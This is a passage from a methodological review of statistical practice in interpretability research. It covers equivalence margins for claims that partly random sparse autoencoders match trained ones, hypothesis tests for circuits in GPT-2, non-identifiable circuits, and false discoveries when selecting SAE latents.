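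A loss of 0.05 is about an eighth of the trained SAE's advantage over the random SAE on RAVEL, 44 per cent on sparse probing, and more than half on automated interpretation, so each metric needs its own margin.

If the claim in dispute is that a random SAE matches a trained one, the difference between those two can't be the positive control. The study needs a third arm that is known to be better, which is the oracle's role:

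| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| All three score alike | The metric is insensitive, so there is no evidence of equivalence |
| The oracle is clearly ahead, and the other two are within the margin | The random SAE matches the trained one on this metric |
| The oracle leads, then the trained SAE, then the random one | The metric works, and training the SAE helped |
| The trained SAE beats the oracle | The metric rewards something other than finding the true features |

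Nobody has a true oracle for a real language model, but a method trained with labels can substitute for one. On RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 with such a method, so scores on the metric can be higher than the trained SAE's as well as lower. The control should also test for a difference about as large as the claimed margin. A metric that can separate an oracle from a random SAE may still fail to detect a loss of a few points, so a stricter control would damage a trained SAE slightly, such as by shuffling a tenth of its dictionary.

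Some interpretability researchers already use positive controls. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how much the co-activation of SAE latents changes after further training. Their positive control was ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, which their method easily detected on general text. On text from the fine-tuning task, the method failed to detect even that, so they called this part of the study uninformative. They also could not distinguish the effect of light reinforcement learning from the variation between repeated runs. They reported a non-detection rather than claiming no effect, because they had set no equivalence margin.

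A positive control can fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes one that removes a direction that should help predict a concept. The test detected the removal for 79 and 100 per cent of features in two layers of Pythia-160m, but for only 55 and 7 per cent in two layers of the larger Pythia-410m. In the layer with the 7 per cent detection rate, 93 per cent of the removals harmed prediction of the concept less than prediction of other text. The manipulation had failed there, so we can infer little about the test from the low detection rate.

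*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) added a repeated word to the test passages as a control, to check whether a statistical rule would detect a distorted ranking of features. This raised the scores but hardly changed their order. The rule detected no harm in any of 200 draws, but with so little distortion to detect, its power to find it in real data is still unknown.

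## Frozen random autoencoders reported as matching trained ones

The claim that a random alternative matches trained SAEs comes mainly from Korznikov and colleagues, who released the first version of their paper in February 2026. In the abstract, they report that the baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for trained SAEs on automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (measured by RAVEL). They write there that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, but nowhere in the paper do they state a margin for how close the scores must be to count as a match. The appendix contains significance tests that mostly favour the trained SAEs, and enough data to test for equivalence.

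### Recovering known features

In the paper's first experiment, which has no random baseline, Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. They made artificial activations by adding up a few of these directions at a time, then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on those activations. They counted a true feature as recovered if some direction in the SAE's dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

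When all features were equally common, two popular SAE designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK keeps the most active latents across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU keeps latents whose activations exceed a learned threshold. When some features were much more common than others, both designs explained up to 71 per cent of the variance and recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE can reconstruct well without finding the true features because many different dictionaries can approximate the same data.

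The experiment is weaker evidence about SAEs in general. A simpler design called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each token, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features when they were equally common and 43 per cent when they were not. TopK was in effect a positive control, since it showed that an SAE could recover the features in the easier setting. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that its success depends on the simplified data, because partly random versions of TopK also score close to the trained one on a real model. The February abstract gave the recovery rate for SAEs as 9 per cent of true features. The abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is more accurate and gives 7 to 9 per cent for three of the four designs.

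Even 7 per cent is far more than chance. A bound that the paper uses elsewhere puts the probability of a random dictionary of this size recovering a single feature below one in a million.

### Three partly random autoencoders

An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes how active each latent is for a given activation vector, and the decoder contains the dictionary directions that are then added up. Training normally adjusts both. Korznikov and colleagues restricted it in three ways:

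- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions stay at random values, and the decoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** both halves learn, but each dictionary direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens per run. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma's layer 12, with 160 latents active on average.

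| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The headline scores for probing and editing come from different baselines, and no baseline is close to the trained SAE on both tasks. The 0.69 on probing comes from the frozen decoder, which is 17 points behind the trained SAE on editing. The 0.73 on editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is 6 points behind on probing with one latent and 13 points behind with five.

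For automated interpretation, Korznikov and colleagues scored the descriptions of 200 latents from each SAE, using 100 passages per latent. Half of the passages activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.88, and the trained one averaged 0.90. But only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7. The tables of results across seeds leave out this metric, so readers can't test it for equivalence as they can the other metrics.

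### "Match" beside the significance tests

The November 2026 version of the paper reports one-sided Welch tests, a form of t-test that allows the two groups to have different spreads, of whether the trained SAEs score higher. Each group has three seeds. There are five baselines because Korznikov and colleagues drew the random values for the frozen encoder and frozen decoder in two ways. With two SAE designs and three layers, that makes 30 comparisons per metric.

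| Metric | Trained SAE significantly higher |
|---|---|
| Explained variance | 30 of 30 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 21 of 30 |
| Causal editing | 20 of 30 |

The paper does not correct for running 90 tests. If there were no real differences, about four or five tests would be significant by chance, but 71 are. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.0006. Many of the probing and editing results would then no longer be significant, including all of those for Llama, where no p-value is below 0.001. That loss of significance would still not be evidence that the frozen and trained autoencoders match.

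Korznikov and colleagues did not apply the significance test to their five-latent probing results, where they acknowledge larger gaps. Applying it to their published averages and standard deviations gives a significant advantage for the trained SAEs in 28 of 30 comparisons.

These counts make the evidence look more extensive than it is. In each setting, the same three trained SAEs are compared with all five baselines, so the 30 comparisons for a metric depend on only six sets of trained SAEs. If one set scored well by luck, all five baselines compared with it would look worse.

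The non-significant results are also concentrated in one baseline, the soft-frozen decoder. Of the 60 comparisons on one-latent probing and causal editing, 19 are not significant, and 10 of those involve this baseline. The baselines with a fully frozen half do significantly worse in 39 of their 48 comparisons.

### Testing for equivalence

The published averages and standard deviations are enough to run the two one-sided tests used in drug trials. For one-latent probing, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.721 ± 0.026 and the frozen decoder scored 0.692 ± 0.014, with three seeds each.

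1. The difference is 0.721 − 0.692 = 0.029.
2. Its standard error is √(0.026²/3 + 0.014²/3) = 0.017.
3. Welch's formula gives about 3.1 degrees of freedom, which reflect how well so few seeds can measure the spread. The critical value for a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level is then 2.33.
4. The 90 per cent interval is 0.029 ± 2.33 × 0.017, or about −0.01 to 0.07.

Guessing gives 0.5, so the trained SAE's gain over chance is 0.221. If the margin is half that gain, or 0.11, the whole interval lies within it and the two SAEs are equivalent. If the margin is 0.05, the interval's upper end lies outside it, so the data don't show equivalence. They also don't show that the trained SAE is better, because the interval includes zero.

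For causal editing, the trained SAE scored 0.720 ± 0.049 and the soft-frozen decoder 0.728 ± 0.038. The difference is −0.008, with a standard error of √(0.049²/3 + 0.038²/3) = 0.036. With a critical value of 2.17, the 90 per cent interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.07, which is about twice as wide as the interval for probing. The averages are nearly identical, but the trained SAE could be 7 points better than the baseline or almost 9 points worse.

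To set a comparable margin, we need to know what a useless SAE would score. An SAE whose edits had no effect would get 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for leaving other facts alone, so its combined RAVEL score would be 0.5. One of the Llama baselines, which failed to train and explained none of the variance, scored 0.485. The trained SAE's gain over 0.5 is about 0.22, and half of that is again 0.11.

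| Comparison | Difference | 90% interval | Margin 0.11 | Margin 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, trained minus frozen decoder | 0.029 | −0.01 to 0.07 | equivalent | not shown |
| Editing, trained minus soft-frozen decoder | −0.008 | −0.09 to 0.07 | equivalent | not shown |

### Choosing a margin for an SAE metric

The choice of margin decides both results, so researchers need to justify it. Keeping half of the gain has a precedent in heart and stroke trials, but the FDA would calculate the gain from the lower end of its confidence interval. With three seeds, the 95 per cent interval for the trained SAE's probing score runs from 0.656 to 0.786. The lower end gives a gain of 0.156, and half of that is 0.078. The frozen decoder still passes with a 90 per cent interval, but not with a 95 per cent interval, whose upper end is 0.083. For editing, the gain calculated this way is about 0.10,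 so the margin is about 0.05 and the soft-frozen decoder fails.

Chance guessing may also be the wrong starting point. The dispute is about what training adds, so the natural placebo is a random SAE that has learned nothing. A random SAE can score well above chance at probing, because a large random dictionary is likely to contain some latents that correlate with any given label. In Chanin's control, the trained SAE scored 0.114 higher than the random one, and half of that is 0.057. A margin of about 0.05 is therefore easier to defend for probing than 0.11, although the control used five latents and a different SAE.

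For editing, the random SAE in that control scored only 0.29, lower than an SAE that does nothing. It could score that low only if its edits often disturbed facts that should have stayed the same. Doing nothing is the stricter baseline, because measuring the gain from 0.29 would allow a margin of 0.20.

Researchers could instead base the margin on the size of gain they already treat as progress. If a paper on a new SAE design would present a 3-point gain on this metric as an improvement, it is inconsistent to call a random decoder's 3-point shortfall negligible.

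If a metric can't detect a difference, no choice of margin will fix that. On Gemma's layer 19 and on Llama, even the trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so every baseline will look close to them unless it does harm. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also treat layer 12 as the informative comparison for this test.

The significant results from those two layers, which are 12 of the 20 significant results for causal editing, are not very informative either, because the gaps are only 0.02 to 0.05. On layer 12, all eight comparisons with a frozen encoder or frozen decoder are significant, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.32. So where the test works, trained SAEs clearly beat the baselines that keep half of the SAE random.

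### Paired seeds

Welch's test treats the trained SAEs and the baselines as unrelated groups. But a soft-frozen SAE and a trained one can start from the same random values and see the same text in the same order. Sharing the initialisation in this way allows a paired test, in which researchers subtract one score from the other for each seed before averaging. Luck that affects both versions then cancels out. If the two sets of scores have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation r, the differences have a standard deviation of

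√(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂)

For causal editing, this is 0.062 if r is 0 and 0.022 if r is 0.9. If r is 0.9, the 90 per cent interval from the same six runs would be about −0.05 to 0.03, just narrow enough to show equivalence within 0.05.

Pairing can widen the interval when there are very few seeds. Three pairs leave only two degrees of freedom, which raises the critical value to 2.92, so pairing narrows the interval only if r is above about 0.46. Readers can't calculate r from the paper's tables, which don't give scores for individual seeds. It may well be high if some starting dictionaries are better than others, and publishing the six scores would let readers check.

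Without pairing, and assuming the two versions are equal, a team would need about 14 seeds of each for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence within 0.05 on editing. A run took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so 28 runs would take about two weeks. That is a long time for a routine check but reasonable for a paper's main claim.

Shared starting points also let researchers compare individual latents across SAEs. Earlier work by Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different seeds share only about 30 per cent of their features. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, therefore trained six SAEs from one initialisation, so that each latent started with the same direction in all six. Two of them had soft-frozen decoders, with limits of 0.8 and 0.9.

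### Is the soft-frozen decoder trivial?

The best evidence that a baseline matches normally trained autoencoders on editing comes from one whose encoder and decoder both learn. Korznikov and colleagues still regard this baseline as close to random.

After 5 per cent of its training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80 per cent of the variance, against 86 per cent at the end, although most of its dictionary directions had moved little. After 10 per cent, most of them still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their starting points. Korznikov and colleagues call this "lazy training" and suggest that an SAE gets most of its performance from small adjustments to random directions. The soft-frozen decoder tests this by preventing the directions from ever moving much further.

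Their other reason is mathematical. In n dimensions, the probability that a random direction has a cosine similarity of at least τ with a given feature is at most e^(−nτ²/2). For n = 2,304 and τ = 0.8, this bound is about 6 × 10⁻³²¹. Even among 73,728 random directions, there is essentially no chance that any is that similar to the feature. If the soft-frozen SAE still scores well, they argue, it must be combining nearly fixed random directions efficiently, without finding the model's features.

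The bound is correct, but it only rules out very close alignment with a feature. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training is free to choose u. If a feature happens to be at right angles to r, the SAE can give d a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so the constraint leaves room for a large learned component. "Nearly fixed" is a poor description of a vector that can turn by 37 degrees.

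The early plateau is also ambiguous. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found a similar pattern in SAEs trained with limited compute, where reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds remained within 1.5 per cent of a random baseline. This supports the view that good reconstruction is weak evidence about the directions. But an SAE could learn useful directions slowly, after reconstruction has nearly stopped improving. The soft-frozen SAE also leaves 21.5 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 14.8 per cent for the trained one.

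The trained encoder matters even more, because freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, and sparse probing and automated interpretation measure only the encoder's output. A frozen encoder is therefore the more appropriate null baseline for these metrics. Trained SAEs score significantly higher than this baseline in 11 of 12 one-latent probing comparisons. Even this baseline is not wholly random, since its biases, thresholds and decoder are still trained, as Shi and colleagues note.

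Noël measured how much a language model's output changed when he switched off one SAE latent. The effect was 2.10 times as large for a trained SAE as for an untrained one, but only 1.19 times as large as for a soft-frozen one (p = 0.021). This suggests that the soft-frozen SAE has most of the advantage that training provides, so it is a poor example of a baseline that has learned nothing. However, training used only 12 million tokens, and Noël warns that any single contrast of this kind depends on how the SAEs were fitted.

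The soft-frozen decoder is still a good test of whether a high score requires large changes in the dictionary's directions. On RAVEL it apparently doesn't, since the soft-frozen decoder reached 0.78 with 320 latents active, slightly above the trained SAE's 0.72 to 0.74. RAVEL may reward something other than learned features, or keeping directions near a random start may be a reasonable way to train an SAE.

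### The best of five baselines

The paper's summary rows compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline scored highest on each metric. For BatchTopK on layer 12, the highest-scoring baseline was the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for explained variance and editing. Korznikov and colleagues also tried two kinds of random starting values and used the better-performing kind for each baseline in their main results.

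Choosing the best baseline after seeing the scores favours the baselines, because the highest of several averages is partly due to chance. If all five baselines had the same true score and a standard deviation of 0.02 between seeds, the highest of their three-seed averages would be expected to exceed that score by about 0.013, almost half of the 0.029 gap on probing. The real bias is probably smaller because the baselines clearly differ, but training new seeds of the chosen baseline would remove it.

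Even with this advantage, the best baseline does worse than the trained SAE on one-latent probing in all six combinations of design and layer. The gap ranges from 0.002 to 0.077 and averages 0.033, so the headline pair is fairly typical.

Different baselines win on different metrics, and whether this matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. To show that a metric can be satisfied without learned directions, one needs only a baseline that satisfies it, and this can be a different baseline for each metric. But showing that SAEs are no better than random requires a single baseline that matches them on every metric, which Korznikov and colleagues did not find.

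### From doubting SAEs to doubting the metrics

The February abstract concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The ICML abstract keeps the same three pairs of scores and the word "match", but concludes that the metrics Korznikov and colleagues and others currently use are "insufficient to certify" that SAEs have learned meaningful features. It also proposes the baselines as a protocol for future evaluations.

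The later conclusion is much better supported. If a partly random SAE can get a high score, then a high score doesn't prove whether a trained SAE has found the model's features. The only direct evidence of failure is the synthetic experiment, where one design succeeded in the easier setting.

Korznikov and colleagues drew both conclusions when the paper came out. In a summary on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, they described SAEs as "barely better than random baselines" but said their core takeaway was that the metrics are too weak. They also wrote that key components of the baselines are "never trained", which is wrong for the soft-frozen decoder that produced the 0.73.

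A version of the headline that the data support would be longer:

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a BatchTopK SAE with a random decoder and a trained encoder scores 0.029 lower than a fully trained SAE on one-latent probing (90 per cent interval for the gap −0.01 to 0.07). An SAE whose decoder keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random initialization scores 0.008 higher than the fully trained SAE on causal editing (−0.07 to 0.09). These results establish equivalence within 0.11 but not within 0.05, and we set neither margin in advance. No single baseline scores close to the trained SAE on both metrics, and trained SAEs reconstruct activations better in every setting. High scores on these metrics are therefore weak evidence that an SAE's dictionary directions were learned.

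The protocol in the November version would make such claims easier to check. Researchers following it would train all three baselines on the same data as a new SAE, use several seeds where feasible, and judge the gap on each metric separately. But they wouldn't have to set a margin, so two teams could get the same gap and disagree about whether the SAE had passed.

### How later papers have used the result

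No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared, but several papers have repeated or qualified the claim, and some state it more strongly than the original. Noël includes reconstruction among the metrics on which the baselines match trained SAEs, although it is the one metric on which the baselines do worse in every comparison. Chen and colleagues summarise the finding as "random feature directions match trained dictionaries", which omits the fact that the encoder was trained.

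Shi and colleagues conclude that the results limit what high scores can establish about learned directions, but that they don't show dictionary learning is ineffective in general. They also cite a test by Makelov and colleagues in which a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries. That test used GPT-2 small on sentences where the model must predict which of two people receives something. It measured whether editing a few latents could reproduce the effect of replacing an activation with one from a different sentence.

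Two papers from October 2026 used random encoders. In their study of fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues replaced the SAE with 32,768 random directions and kept the number of active latents about the same. The random version detected ordinary fine-tuning as well as the trained SAE did, and neither could detect reinforcement learning. The researchers therefore dropped the idea that detection is evidence about learned features, but noted that the method takes less compute if it doesn't need a trained SAE. They tested only one random dictionary and limited their conclusion to it.

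The other paper got the opposite result. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE latents to match corresponding items in formal mathematics, knowledge graphs and different languages, giving more weight to rare latents. Its control is a random encoder with the same number of latents (131,072), the same sparsity and the same weighting. Under a rule fixed in advance, the paper would keep its title if the trained SAE did significantly better than the random encoder on at least 12 of 16 tasks. The trained SAE did better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other.

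The differences were also large. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.55 higher on formal mathematics and 0.07 to 0.30 higher on knowledge-graph and cross-lingual terms. The random encoder did worse than the model's ordinary activations on every task.

The rule could also have led the paper to credit its results to the weighting of rare latents instead of the learned features, even if those features helped a great deal. This would have happened if the random encoder had been "within noise" of the SAE on at least eight tasks, which could have occurred just because the test was small or noisy.

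## Testing circuits against the full model and against random circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers claim carries out a particular task. Unlike an SAE, which is meant to show what a network represents, a circuit is meant to show how the network computes something. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces five tests of claims about circuits, some comparing the circuit with the full model and some with random circuits.

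### Running a circuit on its own

The usual example is indirect object identification (IOI). After "Mary and John went for a walk, and John gave an apple to", the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, can predict this, and researchers have found a circuit in it that seems to be responsible for the prediction.

To define a circuit, researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Edges connect each component to the later components that receive its output. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges. A circuit keeps some of them and cuts the rest.

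When researchers cut an edge, the component it fed still needs an input. They can supply zeros or patch in the value that the edge carries on a similar prompt with one detail changed. In the greater-than task, for example, the model must complete "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The altered prompt replaces 1973 with 1901, so nearly any ending is correct.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit then reproduces the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues use

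F = average of (s_model − s_circuit)²

where s is the score for the task on one input. For IOI, s is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one (a logit is the raw number that the model converts into a probability). Lower values of F are better.

The result depends on which edges researchers cut. Many evaluations keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the edges that the search selected.

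### Equivalence, independence and minimality

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two were in transformers that a compiler called Tracr had built from short programs, so the right circuits were known in advance. The other four, which researchers had found in trained models, were IOI, greater-than, induction (repeating whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same text), and docstring (naming the next variable in the documentation of a Python function).

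The equivalence test compares the scores of the circuit and the model on each input. The null hypothesis is that each is about equally likely to beat the other:

|P(s_circuit > s_model) − ½| < 0.1

The statistic is the distance between ½ and the share of inputs on which the circuit wins, and the tolerance is 0.1.

For the independence test, the researchers remove the circuit and run the rest of the model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the remainder's scores should be unrelated to the full model's. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of scores are exactly independent. The test statistic is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which also detects non-linear relationships, and they compute the p-value by shuffling one set of scores.

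The minimality test checks whether a circuit contains useless edges. The researchers remove one edge and record the average change in the score. For comparison, they add a random path to the circuit and remove one of the added edges. The null hypothesis for each edge is that removing it changes the score more than removing a randomly added edge does in over 90 per cent of cases. A circuit fails if they reject this hypothesis for any edge after a Bonferroni correction.

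| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled (two) | none, always ties | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass (p = 0.67) | pass |
| IOI | 24% | fail | fail (p = 0.01) | fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | fail | fail (p < 0.001) | fail |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail (p = 0.01) | unclear |

The result for the docstring circuit is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The main results list the circuit as passing, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from random additions. The minimality failures are also large in practice, since about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and a fifth of the IOI circuit's can be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

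### Which way the null hypothesis runs

In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the desirable property, so a circuit passes unless there is enough evidence against it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often a flawed circuit would pass. This makes the induction circuit's pass on the independence test hard to interpret. Its HSIC is 0.001, the same to three decimals as for the IOI and docstring circuits, which both failed, and its dataset has only 40 sequences.

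The equivalence test's p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from an even split as the observed one, assuming that the circuit's true chance of winning is 0.6, the edge of the tolerance. A test of the kind used in clinical trials would instead require evidence that the chance of winning lies between 0.4 and 0.6, using a one-sided test against each limit.

| Inputs | Circuit wins | Null: equivalent | Null: not equivalent |
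|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | passes (p = 0.051) | not shown (p = 1.00) |
| 25 | 6 | passes (p = 0.074) | not shown (p = 0.97) |
| 50 | 12 | fails (p = 0.013) | not shown (p = 0.99) |
| 50 | 25 | passes (p = 1.00) | not shown (p = 0.098) |
| 76 | 38 | passes (p = 1.00) | equivalent (p = 0.049) |

With six inputs, a circuit passes the original test even if it loses every time. The second and third rows use IOI's actual win rate of 24 per cent, which passes with 25 inputs but fails with 50. Under the reversed test, an even split passes only with 76 or more inputs. If the circuit and the model are evenly matched, researchers need about 220 inputs for an 80 per cent chance of showing it.

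The four failures in the paper remain valid, because rejecting equivalence requires evidence regardless of which side has the burden of proof. A pass, however, would mean little unless the number of inputs were reported.

Reversing the null would not fix the statistic, which counts how often the circuit beats the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the other half would pass, while one that always scores slightly below the model would fail. If the test is taken literally, even an exact copy of the model fails, since it never beats the model. For this reason, Shi and colleagues could not apply the test to the compiled circuits and counted them as passing. A better test would set a margin for the average absolute difference in score and require the upper end of that average's confidence interval to lie below the margin.

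### Random circuits that barely work

In the two looser tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit fails. To test sufficiency, Shi and colleagues build 100 random circuits, adding random paths from input to output until each circuit reaches a chosen size. The test statistic is the share of these circuits that are less faithful than the circuit under test, and the null hypothesis is that the true share is below 90 per cent. To pass at the 5 per cent level, the circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100.

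All four discovered circuits beat random circuits. The random circuits were 30 per cent of the model's size for induction and docstring, and 90 per cent for IOI and greater-than.

Random circuits are easy to beat. Suppose a task needs 30 particular edges. A random circuit that includes each of the model's edges with 90 per cent probability has all 30 only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰). A circuit with the 30 necessary edges and a thousand useless ones would therefore easily pass a test against random circuits. Passing rules out only the possibility that any part of the model of that size would do, which is about as informative as showing that a probe beats chance.

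The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. The null hypothesis is that removing the circuit does more damage in at most 90 per cent of comparisons. All four circuits passed when the random circuits were drawn from the rest of the model, but docstring failed when they were drawn from the whole model. Strangely, for IOI and greater-than, removing the entire model by patching did less damage than removing only the circuit. This didn't happen when the removed parts were set to zero instead, so the damage partly reflects the patched-in values.

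A harder test is to compare a circuit with other circuits that do something useful, such as circuits for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) did this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* for six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models. They found the circuits with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. On most tasks, removing the task's own circuit reduced accuracy more than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. But it reduced accuracy only slightly more than removing another task's circuit, by an average of 0.7 percentage points for EAP-IG and 5.4 for RelP. Most of these circuits would pass a test against random parts of the model yet tell us little about their own task, because they largely consist of the same MLP blocks.

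Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4 per cent of any one example's circuit. SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons.

The circuits that the same search finds in randomly initialised networks would be another hard-to-beat reference class, as in the Monte Carlo test for probes.

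### Circuits that change with the data and settings

Most search methods estimate how much each edge affects the output, average these estimates over a set of prompts and keep the edges with the largest effects. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the resulting circuit depends on the prompts. They bootstrapped the original dataset, resampling it with replacement to create 100 new ones, and ran the search on each.

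Méloux and colleagues compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks, which for two circuits of 100 edges means about 72 shared edges. It was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its bootstrap average is above 0.8, or about 89 shared edges out of 100.

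The choice of settings can affect which circuit is found more than the choice of data does. In a small Llama model, two groups of settings produced greater-than circuits with 10 and 28 edges. The circuits shared only three edges, yet each disagreed with the model on about 20 per cent of inputs. The paper's lowest overlap, 0.071 for IOI, is less informative because the circuits compared were poor, all disagreeing with the model on at least 69 per cent of inputs. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

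Circuits with different edges may still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using prompts with rarer or more common tokens. The circuits differed, but those found on rare tokens also worked on common ones and vice versa. The study had 80 per cent power to detect an advantage of 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy on a circuit's own kind of token, depending on the model. As a positive control, they ran the same tests on a set of small transformers trained to use two different rules, and did find a difference. They are right to report "no reliable evidence" of specialisation, but their stronger claim, that the circuits "implement the same computation", needs an equivalence margin.

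*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task and found that a circuit for one variant often failed on the other. Researchers can't tell from a list of edges whether two circuits work differently, so they have to run each circuit on the other variant's inputs.

### Several circuits that fit equally well

More prompts would reduce sampling variation, but they would not resolve non-identifiability, where several incompatible circuits fit the model perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to check every circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, and each had, on average, about 536 consistent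 interpretations as a set of logic gates. When they repeated the experiment with other small networks, none had exactly one interpretation.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in GPT-2 by penalising each new search for reusing edges from earlier circuits. It found two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that always scored the right name above the wrong one when all edges outside the circuit were set to zero. The circuits share 96 edges, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would.

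These circuits may be less different than they look. Only 11 edges appeared in every circuit across 20 runs of the search, but those 11 alone were over 90 per cent accurate. Much of the rest of each circuit could therefore be unnecessary additions to a shared mechanism. Chen, Jin and colleagues reply that no edge is indispensable. They identified the three most important edges, split the task in two by the order of the names, and found working circuits for each half that used none of the three. For the whole task, though, the search found no circuit above 80 per cent accuracy without those edges. The evidence that a real language model has entirely separate circuits for one task is therefore weaker than the evidence that toy networks do.

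An example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why no p-value can solve the problem. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Circuits with only A, only B, or both nodes all reproduce the output perfectly.

The three circuits fit equally well on every possible input, so no test of fit can choose between them. A test against random circuits may reject the hypothesis that A is no better than random, but that isn't evidence against B. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help either, because A and B are interchangeable. That choice also discards the circuit with both nodes, which is the only complete description of the mechanism.

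A different experiment can separate them. If researchers set A to 1 while X is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidates, so the paper recommends reporting every circuit consistent with the evidence. Any of the three is enough to predict the output from X, but someone who removed A to stop the behaviour would find that B still produced it.

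## Picking features out of tens of thousands without false discoveries

A search through tens of thousands of latents will turn up some that fit a concept by luck. The dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained have 73,728 latents. If none is associated with deception and a researcher tests each one at the 5 per cent level, about 3,700 will pass. If 50 really are associated with deception and all 50 pass, nearly 99 per cent of the latents that pass will still be false positives.

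Controlling the false discovery rate would shorten the list, but it wouldn't correct the score of whichever latent came first. Suppose the researcher has 200 texts, half of them deceptive, and every latent sorts them no better than a coin flip. A latent's accuracy then averages 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The best of 73,728 independent latents will typically be about 4.3 standard deviations above that average, so it will score about 65 per cent on those texts and 50 per cent on new ones. With 2,000 texts the best latent would still score about 55. (Real latents overlap and many are rarely active, so the inflation is usually smaller.)

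Picking the highest-scoring latent also overstates its accuracy when the latents do work. If 20 latents each have a true accuracy of 70 per cent, the top scorer will get about 76 per cent on 200 texts.

### Comparing each latent with a synthetic copy

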